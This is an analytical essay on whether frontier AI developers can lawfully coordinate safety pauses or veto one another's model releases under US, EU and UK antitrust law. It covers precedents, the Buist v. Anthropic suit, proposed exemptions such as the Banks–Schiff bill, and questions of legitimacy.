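A group boycott is an agreement among competitors to refuse to deal with another firm or to shut it out. A release veto would become one if the members enforced it by cutting off a developer that ignored it.

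In *Fashion Originators' Guild* (1941), dress designers and manufacturers had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked cheap copies of their designs, which the law did not then protect. The Guild had 176 member manufacturers, employed shop inspectors and fined members who broke its rules. The Supreme Court called the Guild an "extra-governmental agency" and upheld an order to stop the boycott. The Court held that even if copying had been unlawful everywhere, the manufacturers could not enforce that law themselves through a boycott.

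In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), a small appliance shop in San Francisco alleged that the department store next door had persuaded ten national manufacturers and their distributors to refuse to supply the shop or to charge it more. The lower courts dismissed the case because customers could buy the same appliances from hundreds of other shops. The Supreme Court reversed, saying that a boycott is not acceptable merely because its victim is too small to matter to the economy. Developers therefore couldn't defend a boycott of one start-up by pointing to the other models on sale.

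The Court was more lenient in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985). A buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled a member without notice or a hearing. The Court held that the per se rule did not apply unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something firms needed to compete. By this test, the Frontier Model Forum could probably expel a member that released a model against its advice, since a company can compete without the Forum's warnings. But three of the Forum's members, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also the largest sellers of cloud computing. If they agreed to refuse to sell computing power to any developer whose model the group had rejected, the arrangement would be much closer to the boycotts in the two older cases.

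### Safety standards that shut out a rival

*Radiant Burners* (1961) closely parallels a refusal to supply computing power. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and burner makers, tested gas burners and gave a seal of approval to those it judged safe. Radiant Burners alleged that the Association twice refused its burner a seal, and that the utilities then refused to supply gas for it. It said the tests were not objective, that its competitors influenced them, and that its burner was safer and more efficient than approved ones. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the allegations were true, but it held that the alleged conduct, if proved, would violate section 1 of the Sherman Act.

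A standards body can be liable even for conduct it knew nothing about. In *Hydrolevel* (1982), a small company was winning customers for a device that shuts off a boiler when the water runs low. An executive at the leading maker of such devices was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code. He helped draft a question to the Society, and the committee's chairman wrote a reply implying that the small company's device was unsafe. The leading maker's sales staff showed the reply to customers. The Society had neither approved the scheme nor profited from it, but the Supreme Court held it liable because the two men had acted with its apparent authority.

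*Allied Tube* (1988) began with a vote on the National Electrical Code, which many governments adopt as law. A maker of plastic pipe for electrical wiring proposed that the code allow its product. Steel pipe makers recruited 230 new members of the association that wrote the code to vote against the proposal, and it failed by 394 votes to 390. Plastic pipe raised real safety questions, including whether it would give off toxic fumes if it burned. A jury nevertheless awarded the plastic pipe maker $3.8 million before trebling, and the Supreme Court upheld the steel companies' liability. The Court said that private standards can benefit competition if they rest on expert judgment and the procedure keeps members with a commercial interest from biasing the result.

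A vote by frontier developers on a rival's release lacks that protection, because all the voters compete with the applicant. Adding three independent assessors, as in the earlier example, would help, but the four rivals would still hold a majority. A panel of only outsiders would be legally safer.

### Whether safety is a defence

Developers facing an antitrust suit would naturally argue that the model was dangerous. The main obstacle to this defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). The Society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The Society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the rule of reason, defendants can argue that their agreement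 helps competition, but not that competition itself is harmful. The Court added that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the statute, and that arguments for one should be made to Congress.

The Court took the same position in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), when it rejected the argument that it should relax the law for college sports because restrictions on athletes' benefits served social aims. The best precedent on the other side is a 1993 federal appeals court decision about an agreement between the Ivy League universities and MIT to base financial aid only on need and to offer the same student similar terms. The court held that the trial judge should have considered MIT's argument that the agreement gave more poor students a chance to attend. The parties settled before any court decided whether that argument was strong enough to win.

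Antitrust experts disagree about how much room this leaves for AI companies. Felstead's 2025 paper suggests that most safety cooperation, such as testing one another's models or sharing incident reports, would probably survive the rule of reason. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver implies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected anonymous opinions from antitrust experts, one of whom thought the ordinary rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another objected that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition, and feared that if courts could consider safety, they could consider many other social objectives too.

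Much of this disagreement concerns different kinds of cooperation. Sharing a test doesn't stop anyone from selling a model, so a court may never need to weigh safety against competition, as it would with a joint veto. Developers could try to present safety as a matter of product quality, since customers prefer AI agents that don't delete their files. That argument works less well for a catastrophe, whose victims would mostly be people who never bought the product. Felstead acknowledges that judges might be more sympathetic for this reason, but after *Alston* a developer would be unwise to rely on that sympathy.

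### Two groups of carmakers

The closest precedents for an agreement to hold back technology come from the car industry. In the 1950s, scientists traced much of Los Angeles's smog to car exhaust, and the American manufacturers set up a joint research programme. They also agreed to share pollution-control patents royalty-free. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued the four main carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had used the programme to avoid competing and had agreed to install new devices only on the same date. The carmakers had told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models, but they fitted them to the 1966 models after the state approved four devices from outside firms in 1964.

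The companies settled later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing. They promised not to restrain one another's work on pollution controls and to stop exchanging confidential information about it. Because of the settlement, no court ruled on whether the alleged agreement was illegal.

In July 2021, the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded between 2009 and 2014 over systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. At technical meetings, the companies coordinated the size of the AdBlue tanks and assured one another that none would clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel purely for restricting technical development.

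The carmakers allegedly kept protective technology from the public, whereas developers with a veto would be trying to protect the public from a product. A judge might well find that difference important under the rule of reason, but it wouldn't matter under the per se rule, because the court would not ask why the companies had agreed. In both car cases, the authorities treated the speed of technical progress as something companies must compete on.

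The precedents also show a risk in common safety standards. Five developers that agree on a minimum could treat it as a maximum, and each would then have less reason to spend more on safety than its rivals. The Commission did accept the carmakers' cooperation on a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks, common quality standards for the fluid and dosing software. An agreement among AI developers on a format for test results would be similar, as long as none of them promised not to exceed the minimum.

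### Joint procedures from least to most exposed

Felstead finds that the more commitment a version of the coordinated pausing scheme requires, the greater its legal risk. His assessment and the older cases together suggest roughly the following order of risk under American law. The order is a judgment, since no court has ruled on any of these designs for AI.

| Procedure | Exposure | Main concern |
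|---|---|---|
| Sharing test results | Low | The results may reveal product plans |
| Common voluntary standards | Low to moderate | Rivals may write them to exclude a competitor |
| Common auditor that only reports | Low to moderate | Members may all act on its reports by mutual understanding |
| Common auditor that can pause every member | Moderate to high | One company's failed test restricts the others |
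| Agreed pause | High | A court may condemn it per se as a limit on output |
| Veto over a member's release | High | Competitors decide whether a product reaches customers |
| Veto over a non-member's release | Very high | It needs a boycott to work |
| Veto over an open-weight release | High for a member, very high for others | It protects paid services from a free alternative |

Even the safest procedure needs some care over what rivals share. Felstead notes that access to an unreleased model may let a competitor infer commercially sensitive facts, and that exchanging launch dates or pricing plans could help companies compete less. But voters need detailed results to make good decisions. An independent panel could largely protect sensitive information and still inform the vote by reviewing the details itself and telling rivals only which danger it had found.

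The common auditor is the most debatable case. Each developer could sign a separate contract with the auditor and promise nothing to its rivals. Felstead thinks that objective tests and an independent auditor would give the developers a reasonable argument for the rule of reason. But if every contract required a company to pause when a rival's model failed, a court could treat the contracts as one agreement, as in the Toys "R" Us case.

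Vetoes on open-weight releases are hard to assess because both the safety argument and the commercial motive for them are at their strongest. Anyone can run published weights without paying the developer, so companies that sell access to their own models would benefit from keeping those weights off the market. A plaintiff would argue to a jury that the members had voted to remove their cheapest competitor.

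### Why a working pause proves the agreement

An effective pause needs a trigger, notice of failed tests, inspections and penalties. Felstead observes that these features also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. With a written trigger and a team of inspectors, the developers could hardly claim that they had each decided independently to stop.

Cartels need much the same features. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that companies colluding on price must be able to detect members who secretly charge less, because each gains by cheating while the others comply. The dress manufacturers used shop inspections and fines for this purpose. A judge may therefore think that developers who inspect one another's training records and collect penalties resemble a cartel, whatever their motives.

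Removing these features lowers the legal risk but also makes the pause less effective. If each developer decides for itself whether to follow a rival's example, there may be no agreement, but the most optimistic developer remains free to act. The penalties in a binding contract might also prove useless, because courts generally refuse to enforce illegal agreements. A developer that wanted to leave the pause could argue that the contract was void.

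### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the first lawsuit over an alleged AI slowdown on 18 September 2026, six days after the exchange between chief executives. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* places the plaintiffs in Florida and California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country and ask for treble damages and an order against the alleged agreement.

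The plaintiffs argue that competitors can restrict output by slowing the rate at which their products improve, so that subscribers get less for their money than they would have under competition. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. They also accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

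The complaint contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that it relies on press reports and executives' public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement by AI employees as evidence that coordination began earlier. Acting in public is not in itself a defence, and *Interstate Circuit* gives some support to the idea that companies can conspire by accepting an invitation.

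The plaintiffs also rely on what the companies said about antitrust law. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow government waiver, and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. They present the first remark as evidence of knowledge of the legal risk and the second as evidence of intent to go ahead regardless. This argument is weak, because a careful company considers the law before it acts, and Altman may have believed that his company's plans were legal.

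A more basic difficulty is that the alleged agreement has no clear terms. The executives named no rate of progress, start date or capability limit. Agreeing that AI should slow down is not the same as promising to slow down, and under *Twombly* the plaintiffs need facts that suggest a promise. The case looks weakest against SpaceXAI, which OpenAI's policy chief did not mention in his account of the private talks.

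The companies can also argue that much of what they said was a request for government action. Since *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court has generally protected companies that lobby together, even for laws that would hurt their competitors. This protection wouldn't cover a private agreement to slow down while they waited for a law.

The plaintiffs would then have to prove harm by showing that a model arrived later, or was worse, because of the agreement. That is difficult because they sued less than a week after the main events the suit describes. Anthropic's decisions in November to delay a training run and pause general releases could help them, but Anthropic made those decisions about its own models, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to independent restraint.

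By early December 2026, no court was publicly known to have ruled on the claims or allowed the case to proceed on behalf of all subscribers. If the suit survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs could demand internal messages and notes of the companies' private talks, which would be much better evidence than the public statements. The suit could also test the safety defence directly because, as Stan notes, the complaint doesn't accuse the companies of inventing their fears.

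### Europe and Britain

EU law covers more kinds of coordination but allows a more structured defence. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between companies, decisions by their associations and looser "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition. A standards authority's vote could therefore be illegal as an association's decision, even without proof that its members had a separate contract.

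The companies can still justify a restriction if they prove four things. The restriction must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit, the restriction must be indispensable, and substantial competition must remain. In principle this defence is available even for the most serious agreements, whereas the American per se rule allows no such defence. A safety veto that covered all the leading developers could still fail the last condition.

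EU courts have also tolerated some restrictions that serve a public aim. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice allowed the Dutch bar to forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the bar could reasonably consider the ban necessary for the proper practice of law. In 2023, the Court made clear that this reasoning doesn't protect agreements whose object is to restrict competition. The Commission had classified the diesel cartel as that kind of agreement.

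Britain's Competition Act 1998 has nearly the same prohibition and exemption. In both systems, fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, but private claimants normally recover only their actual loss instead of three times as much. British law also makes it a crime for individuals to arrange certain cartels, including agreements to limit supply. The offence doesn't cover arrangements whose details the companies properly publish in advance, so executives who announced a pause this way could avoid prosecution, though their companies could still be fined.

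## Ways to make joint decisions lawful

Developers that want to share test results mainly need reassurance, because a court would probably allow it. Those that want to agree on a pause, or to veto one another's releases, need something that removes their liability. The table lists seven American routes to legal protection, roughly from weakest to strongest. Joint petitioning is hard to rank because its protection is firm but covers only the request to the government.

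| Route | Who must approve? | Likely time | Protects information sharing? | Protects a release veto? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission | Months | Partly | No |
| Business review letter | Justice Department | Months, or days in an emergency | Partly | Hardly |
| Research and standards statutes | Nobody, but companies must give notice | Immediate | Limits damages | No |
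| Section 708 agreement | The President or a delegate, and the attorney general | Several months | Yes | Possibly |
| Joint petitioning | Nobody | Immediate | Only as far as the petition needs it | No |
| New exemption | Congress and the President | A year or more | Yes | Depends on the wording |
| Statute ordering the pause | Congress and the President | A year or more | Only if it says so | Makes one unnecessary |

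### Reassurance from the enforcers

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share enforcement of federal antitrust law, can announce how they intend to treat a kind of cooperation. Their 2000 guidelines on collaborations among competitors included safety zones in which they would normally not object. One zone covered partners whose combined market share was no more than 20%. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent efforts could compete with it. A group containing most frontier developers would have fallen outside both.

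The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because they considered them outdated. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal, as Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. In 2026, the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and several other groups asked the agencies to cover AI security in the new guidelines, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

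There is a precedent in cybersecurity. In April 2014, the two agencies declared that antitrust law should not stop companies from legitimately sharing information about cyber threats. The declaration helped, but it didn't bind private plaintiffs or protect companies from claims under state law, and Congress passed an exemption 20 months later. New guidance on AI would have the same limits. It would probably be enough for shared testing, which gives customers little to sue over, but it would do little to protect a veto, because subscribers like those in the *Buist* case could still demand treble damages.

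A business review letter is more specific because it covers only one plan. Companies describe a plan they have not yet started, and the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge it, though it can change its mind. Just Security objects that such reviews often take months, which is too slow for a newly discovered danger. But in March 2020, the Department and the FTC promised answers within seven days on projects to fight the pandemic, and the Department soon cleared a plan by medical suppliers to cooperate on protective equipment. They could make the same promise for AI safety with little effort. The Department seems unlikely to issue a favourable letter on a veto, and such a letter would not stop private lawsuits.

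### Statutes that limit the damages

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984, gives joint research ventures two advantages. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason. If the partners notify both agencies within 90 days of signing their agreement, plaintiffs can also recover only their actual loss. In the earlier example of an agreed six-month delay, this limit would cut the award from $900 million to $300 million.

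A shared testing laboratory would fit the Act well, but the delay in the example would not, because the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes amending it to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, if they are temporary and open to review. Just Security adds that much useful cooperation is informal. A researcher who spots a flaw may want to call a counterpart at another company, and the two have no contract to register.

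A 2004 law extends similar protection to organisations that write standards through an open and balanced process with a right of appeal. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could try to qualify, but it might not count as balanced if its three largest members controlled it. The protection covers only the organisation, so plaintiffs could still sue the member companies for three times their loss.

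### Agreements under government supervision

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act provides much stronger protection. If the President or a delegated official finds that there may be a direct threat to national defence or preparedness, the government can invite competitors to draw up a voluntary agreement. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so a model able to break into power or hospital networks would plausibly qualify as such a threat.

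The government supervises the agreement closely. An official chairs the meetings at which companies develop it, and the government keeps a full transcript. After consulting the FTC's chairman, the attorney general must find that no arrangement with less anticompetitive effect would achieve the agreement's purpose. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. The defence fails for anyone who used the agreement in order to violate antitrust law.

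In 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment. It held a public meeting in May, and the agreement took effect in August. Other agreements have secured ships and tankers for the military. These agreements were all meant to get more goods or services to the people who needed them, whereas a release veto would hold a product back. Section 708 doesn't clearly rule this out, but the first agreement to include such a veto would probably end up in court. It would also need the cooperation of the president, who has dismissed fears of AI catastrophe as a hoax.

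### Asking the government together

*Noerr* protects competitors that lobby the government together, and they don't need prior permission. Five developers could draft a licensing bill, testify for it, or jointly ask the Commerce Department to restrict a dangerous kind of release, but they couldn't safely agree to stop work while they waited for an answer. The protection also depends on whom they lobby. In *Allied Tube*, steel pipe makers argued that they had only been lobbying over a safety code, and the Supreme Court rejected this because the body they lobbied was a private association. A campaign inside an industry standards authority would have the same problem.

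### The Banks and Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the U.S. Senate on 23 July 2026. A companion bill in the House started with five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026).

The bill would allow two things. Companies could exchange information or help one another to deal with a listed AI security risk. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI in order to reduce such a risk, if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice that named the risk and the scope of the restriction. The listed risks are:

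- theft or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to any of these
- weak protection against unauthorised access

This list is a fairly good fit for the actions that most need a joint decision. It would cover a model whose published weights could help someone build a weapon, and a model that builds its successor with little human involvement.

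A company that relied on the exemption would have to show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing a listed risk. "Exclusive" means that no more than an insubstantial part of the action may serve other ends. This is hard for rivals to prove. If four developers vote down a fifth company's model and one of the four has an internal message welcoming the extra time for its own launch, that developer could lose its defence. Because the defence depends on motive, a lawsuit could run for years before a court accepted it.

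A notice has to describe a specific risk, so one notice probably couldn't cover a standing right to veto whatever the members might build. The group would need to send a new notice before each refusal, but it would not have to wait for a reply. The Justice Department would have to keep the notices from the public, so a customer or start-up harmed by an agreement might never learn that it existed.

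The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) states that the bill explicitly prohibits boycotts, price-fixing and other abuses, but the bill's text excludes them only from the part on exchanging information and assistance, not from the part on agreed delays. Three cloud companies that refused computing power to a developer outside their group could therefore argue that the exemption covers them because they were limiting dangerous training. That argument might well fail, since courts usually read antitrust exemptions narrowly, but Congress could settle the matter by applying the exclusion to both parts.

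The bill also has no necessity test. The attorney general could stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if it was likely to increase the listed risks overall, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead. The attorney general apparently could not stop a sincere agreement just because it was much broader or longer than it needed to be.

Google, the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund endorsed the bill, but their support may not extend to a pause, since the sponsors' announcement focuses on Chinese espionage and doesn't mention agreed delays. Just Security's article makes the fullest case for the delay provision. It argues, for instance, that companies might want to give the government more than 30 days with an unreleased model but fear falling behind competitors if they do so alone. Its authors work with the Law Reform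 Institute, which advised the sponsors.

### The attempt through the defence bill

Ten days before introducing their bill, Banks and Schiff had proposed a similar exemption as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment, which appears in the Congressional Record after *Senate Resolution 801* (2026), was narrower. It protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate a delay, but not the agreement to delay, so developers could still have been sued for carrying out a pause they had been free to discuss.

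*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had earlier secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defence bill. The exemption seems to have been dropped during negotiations. In mid-November, antitrust experts were still debating whether Congress should create one.

### The dispute over a waiver

Common testing standards are probably lawful already, but an agreed limit on the pace of development probably isn't. This distinction makes it easier to reconcile Amodei's request in September for a narrow waiver with OpenAI's reply that it needed none. According to Just Security, Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that members had discussed how to identify distillation attacks but not how to counter them, because of antitrust concerns.

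Ferguson gave the administration's first public reaction on 15 September, saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that request regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He argued that the regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the existing ones cooperate, but said this was his personal opinion. Two Republican senators rejected an exemption the same day (Mark, 2026, *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*), and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also opposed it. At the end of the month, the FTC opened an investigation into possible consumer harms at OpenAI and Anthropic (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

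It is unclear how broad an exemption the companies want. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they have approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond permission to talk. Outside the administration, Hanley and Rao (2026) also criticize the request in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling it a ruse and arguing that companies can hold properly structured safety talks without it.

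Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed an exemption but wanted agency guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries that set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can amend it more easily than Congress can amend a statute. A third thought the better solution was to regulate AI before release.

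Ferguson's suspicion seems justified for an open-ended exemption, which would let the largest companies decide how fast their own market moves. It is less justified for an exemption that covers one named danger at a time and makes companies prove their motives. The experts' preference for guidance is sensible for testing and standards, but guidance can't make a joint veto legally safe. Anyone who opposes an exemption should therefore either oppose joint vetoes too or want the government to make the decision.

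### A law that orders the pause

If a federal statute required every developer to stop at a stated capability, the antitrust problem would largely disappear. Felstead explains that obeying a legal command is not a conspiracy. The statute would also bind developers that never wanted to join, which no exemption can do. He considers it the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

A state could also order a pause. Since *Parker v. Brown* (1943), federal antitrust law has not applied to restraints that a state imposes as its own policy. But the state can't simply hand the decision to the companies. North Carolina let a board of mostly practising dentists regulate dentistry, and the board told other businesses to stop whitening teeth. In 2015, the Supreme Court held that the board had no immunity, because active competitors controlled it and the state didn't supervise them. A state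 panel of frontier developers would need real supervision by officials who could overrule it.

### Europe and Britain

An American exemption would not protect developers from European or British law, and they all sell in both markets. Under Article 101(3) of the EU treaty, companies normally judge for themselves whether an agreement meets its four conditions. They can ask the European Commission for informal guidance on new questions, but the Commission doesn't have to answer.

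The nearest precedent for a joint refusal to sell is an agreement among washing machine manufacturers. In a decision that took effect in 2000, the European Commission allowed manufacturers with more than 90% of the European market to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient models. The agreement reduced choice and raised some prices, but buyers would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills, and the Commission estimated the environmental benefit to society at more than seven times that cost. The companies still competed on price, brand and performance. A veto among all the leading AI developers could therefore meet the condition that substantial competition must survive, as long as it covered only one dangerous ability.

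The Commission's 2023 guidelines on sustainability agreements are the closest general model. Under them, a common standard is unlikely to break the law if the process is transparent and open to every competitor, nobody has to join, and members may exceed the standard. Members must also share no more sensitive information than they need and give outsiders access to the result. The standard must either not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or its members must together have no more than 20% of the market. Shared testing could meet most of these conditions, but a binding veto could not and would need the full defence.

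The hardest condition for a veto to meet is that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit. Suppose a delay costs subscribers €300 million in lost quality and reduces the probability of an attack that would do €10 billion of damage. If everyone's safety counts, the delay is worthwhile once it lowers that probability by three percentage points. If only the subscribers' safety counts, and they would suffer 15% of the damage, it has to lower the probability by 20 points. The EU guidelines generally require that the product's own customers benefit enough to make up for the harm to them.

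Britain's Competition and Markets Authority takes a broader view of climate agreements, counting benefits to all British consumers under its 2023 guidance. It also offers informal advice and promises not to fine companies that follow it. The authority could publish similar guidance for AI safety, although private claimants could still sue. Ministers can go further by excluding agreements from the main prohibition for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". In March 2020 they did so within weeks to let supermarkets coordinate food supplies. Such an order could protect even a release veto if ministers were persuaded the danger was comparable.

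### Keeping a permitted agreement from becoming a cartel

Whatever route developers use, the most valuable safeguard is a rule that when the group blocks a model because of a dangerous ability, every member should have to hold back its own models with the same ability until the refusal lapses. A rival that voted no to protect its sales would then delay its own product too. The rule doesn't restrain a member that has no comparable model and wants time to catch up, so independent assessors should still hold most of the votes.

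The agreement should impose the mildest restriction that deals with the danger, as section 708 and EU law require. If the danger comes from publishing a model's weights, for example, the group should block publication but allow access through the developer's servers. Members should remain free to adopt stricter safeguards than the agreement demands, so that the common minimum does not become a maximum, as it did with the German carmakers. The agreement should not let members punish outsiders by refusing them computing power, data or customers.

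Employees who see a rival's application should not set prices or launch dates at their own company. The Banks and Schiff bill would require internal controls on how companies use the information they receive. Section 708 has two more protections worth copying, an official at meetings and a transcript of what is said. The Justice Department should also publish each notice after removing attack methods and trade secrets.

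Published reasons matter because favouritism would take too long to detect from statistics alone. Suppose a group refuses 10% of applications from its founding members and 30% of equally safe ones from newer developers. An auditor would need about 60 decisions for each set of applicants to have a good chance of showing that the difference was not due to luck. At ten applications a year from each set, that would take six years.

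Members who learn of an abuse also need a reason to report it. The European Commission waived Daimler's fine because the company revealed the diesel cartel, and American law offers similar leniency. An exemption for AI developers could likewise restore treble damages for a company that misused a safety vote but spare the first member to hand over the evidence.

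## Who has the right to decide

Even if a joint veto were accurate and lawful, people could still ask what right a few companies have to decide for everyone else. Political scientists distinguish three kinds of legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf, writing mainly about the European Union, described input legitimacy, which depends on whether people had a say in a decision that affects them, and output legitimacy, which depends on whether the results serve them well. In 2013, Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the decision-making process is fair, open and accountable.

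### Three tests for a group of developers

A common standard for the first test is that everyone affected by a decision should have a part in making it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin pointed out that who is affected depends on what the voters choose, which in turn depends on who the voters are, so nobody can use the actual effects to pick the voters. He concluded that everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome should have a vote. If a developer wants to publish weights that could help someone start an epidemic, that means the whole world, and a vote among five developers fails the test almost completely.

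Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed a milder standard in 2010, under which people have influence in proportion to their stake. Developers have a somewhat stronger claim under this standard because they have a lot of money at stake. But a person who could die in an epidemic has more at stake than a company whose launch is delayed.

The developers could pass the second test if they published their rules, heard the applicant and gave reasons. They were less open early on. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* that in September 2026 Sam Altman would not "pre-announce private discussions" among the companies. Some privacy is normal while companies negotiate, but outsiders could not comment on a plan they had not seen.

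The group looks much better on results, because a majority vote lets through far fewer harmful actions than developers deciding alone. Good results can partly make up for people's lack of a say, which is a standard defence of independent central banks. But monthly inflation figures show how well a central bank is doing, while catastrophes are too rare to show whether a group of developers votes well. The group can't earn much trust from its record, so it depends more on an open procedure. On Schmidt's account, an open procedure can't make up for failures on the other two tests, although a bad procedure can undermine success on both.

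### The case against private deciders

The usual argument against letting developers decide has four premises.

1. The public bears most of the risk.
2. The companies that decide profit from the decision.
3. Outsiders have no part in it.
4. Nobody outside the companies can remove the people who decide.

If all four are true, the developers hold power over people who never agreed to it and can't end it, and they have a motive to misuse it.

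The first premise is largely correct. Suppose a release is worth $100 million to its developer and has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million. If the developer could pay at most $1 billion before going bankrupt, its expected cost is $20 million, so it can expect to gain $80 million by going ahead. Customers benefit from the release too, but many of the potential victims aren't customers.

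The second premise is more complicated, because the applicant profits from approval and its rivals profit from refusal. Rivals with a veto are so more likely to block a good product than to approve a bad one, unless they trade approvals. Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer for the *Buist* plaintiffs, objects to leaving safety to "private self-serving agreements" and warns that AI "could kill us all" as a result, according to Fortune. His clients also complain that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. The two complaints are compatible, since self-interest could make the companies too strict with outsiders and too lenient with one another.

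Some critics call the safety warnings a commercial trick. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) replies that several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that independent experts are just as worried. It cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but a sincere person can still have a conflict of interest. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) accepts that the calls for a slower pace may be sincere and adds that a slower pace would also be strategically useful to the leading developers.

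Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects mainly to the third premise. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published the day after the chief executives' exchange in September, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but calls the proposed coordination a cartel. He compares it to credit ratings. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three rating agencies for use in its capital rules without publishing criteria for others to qualify. Gomez notes that 25 years later there were still only three, and that they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

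His history omits that the SEC recognised several more agencies in the 1980s and 1990s, and that by the end of 2000 all of them had merged into Fitch, one of the original three. In 2006 Congress made it easier for agencies to qualify by requiring published criteria. About ten now do, but the original three still issue over 90% of ratings. A group of developers certainly needs published criteria for membership, but these may therefore do little to weaken the companies that wrote the first rules. Gomez also has a commercial interest, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticises.

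The fourth premise needs some qualification. Directors and shareholders can remove a chief executive, and legislators can regulate the company, but the power to remove can be weak in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta. People who are only affected by a release have no equivalent power over either executive.

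### Whether deciding alone is worse

Defenders of joint decisions can reply that one company deciding alone is even less legitimate. Its decision also exposes the public to risk, the company profits directly from going ahead, and it doesn't even have to persuade its rivals.

This reply is convincing for steps that nobody can undo. A developer that publishes dangerous weights decides for everyone, and it has no special right to do so. Requiring its rivals' consent takes away a power it should not have had. The reply is much weaker for reversible steps. Customers can buy an ordinary product elsewhere if one company holds it back, but not if five companies agree to hold it back. Joint control over the pace of the whole industry therefore needs a better justification than joint control over a short list of irreversible actions.

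The reply also compares the group only with the worst alternative. A public authority answers to elected officials, so it does better on the first and fourth premises. In late 2026, no American authority could openly require approval for a release, so the reply had real force then, but it supports only a temporary arrangement.

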